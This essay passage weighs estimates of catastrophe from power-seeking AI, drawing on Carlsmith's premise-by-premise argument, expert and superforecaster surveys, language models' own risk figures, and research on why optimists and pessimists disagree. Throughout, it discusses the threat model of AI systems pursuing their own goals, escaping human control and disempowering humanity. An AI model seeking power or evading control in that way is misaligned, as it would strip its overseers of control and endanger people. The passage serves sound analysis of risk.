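People can underestimate the probability of the whole argument because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Suppose two events each have a 40 percent chance of happening. Someone who treats them as unrelated will calculate a 16 percent chance of both. But if the second is 90 percent likely once the first has happened, the correct answer is 36 percent. The premises of this argument may be related in a similar way. If power-seeking machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety is probably difficult and competition fierce, so worse failures are also more likely.

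The number of premises can also affect the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 percent can reach at most 53 percent when an argument is split into six premises, and 28 percent when the same argument is split into twelve. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. But he also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

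A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous machine out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. If the main route to catastrophe had a 5 percent chance and two independent routes had 3 percent each, the chance of at least one happening would be 10.6 percent. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for other kinds of power-seeking. He leaves out misuse, so his estimate covers only the third fear.

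These problems suggest that 5 percent is too low, but he also gives reasons why it may be too high. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. Most of the people he talks to about the subject are also already worried about it, which may have influenced him.

The more basic difficulty is that these numbers can't be checked against past cases. A weather forecaster can test a 70 percent chance of rain by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, but there is no record of how often a species has built machines more capable than itself and lost control of them. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he reports that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

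Other people's estimates vary far more. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who reviewed his report in 2021 gave probabilities from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The six numbers are therefore more useful for finding which step someone doubts than for measuring the danger.

### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Surveys can show whether Carlsmith's estimate is unusual, though they cannot supply the missing historical record. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the third fear separately from the others. They held three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own.

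MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 risks, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". On average, the experts who rated this risk gave it a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, the figure was about 17 percent.

The experts gave similar estimates for dangers close to the other two fears. With precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe at 11 percent for the concentration of power and 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. So they did not consider machines with their own goals a remote worry compared with the other two, at least over five years.

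But the study defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and even that much damage would fall far short of ending human power. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues, and that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of extreme outcomes.

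The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a stricter threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

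| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress, which is compatible with the smaller effect that the machines' abilities seem to have in the six premises. Somebody who accepts the median estimates and thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 percent. Learning that progress will be rapid would raise this to 10 percent, less than double.

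The question also covers people who use AI to kill, so only part of the 10 percent reflects the third fear. But the question leaves out a future in which everyone survives and machines make all the decisions.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave it 70 percent, and members of the public gave it 35 percent.

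Superforecasters have been much less worried than experts about extinction. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. The questions and participants differed between 2022 and 2026, but the results suggest that superforecasters expect serious accidents and doubt that one would lead to human extinction.

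The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 of the tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, despite the superforecasters' past records. In any case, accuracy about the next three years is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

The most cited survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The survey also asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms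 humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

These older answers may now be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in the spring of 2026 that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. A larger impact isn't necessarily more harmful, but the institute's panel expected faster progress to bring more danger.

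Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad. Many of the respondents were young professionals who expected such AI by 2040. The survey's median forecasts of how well AI would do on tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate, but this does not show that the respondents are right about the consequences of human-level AI.

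AI systems' estimates vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from much of the same human writing and may be repeating a number that is common in it, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent expert opinions.

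### Which beliefs separate the two camps

Such different estimates could come from different values, or from different beliefs about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, to find out which. They used language models to divide each guest's argument into premises, including some that the guest left unstated, and to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

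In the debate about existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could stop harmful ones. Forecasts made up 26 percent, present facts 19 percent, and questions of what is good or bad only 11 percent. In the debate about jobs, nearly half were about forecasts, because the two sides mostly disagreed about whether AI would create new work as earlier machines did.

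The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures. He thinks a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more.

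Yampolskiy sets a very high standard, since people use many technologies that nobody can guarantee to be safe. But even a small yearly risk adds up if failure is permanent. A 0.1 percent chance of losing control each year becomes about 10 percent over a century, and a 1 percent chance becomes about 63 percent. LeCun's position therefore depends on people being able to recover from failures, or on the yearly risk falling as they learn.

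Koçak and colleagues conclude that the debate is mainly about whether AI is designed by its makers or emerges in ways they cannot foresee. Optimists argue that a designed machine will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, while pessimists expect its goals or abilities to escape human control. This is largely a disagreement about how hard it is to build safe machines, the subject of Carlsmith's third premise. But some optimists still see no believable path to building superintelligence in the near future.

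Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be their real ones. But a study that brought the two sides together had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of discussion produced little agreement, and the participants differed over causes and forecasts rather than morals.

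Knowledge of the subject may explain some of the difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety.

Disagreements about forecasts should shrink as the forecast dates pass. If AI progresses gradually and safety measures keep up, for example, Yampolskiy's side should become less worried. It will be much harder to settle whether people could recover from a serious loss of control, because recovering from many small failures is little evidence about one too large to undo.
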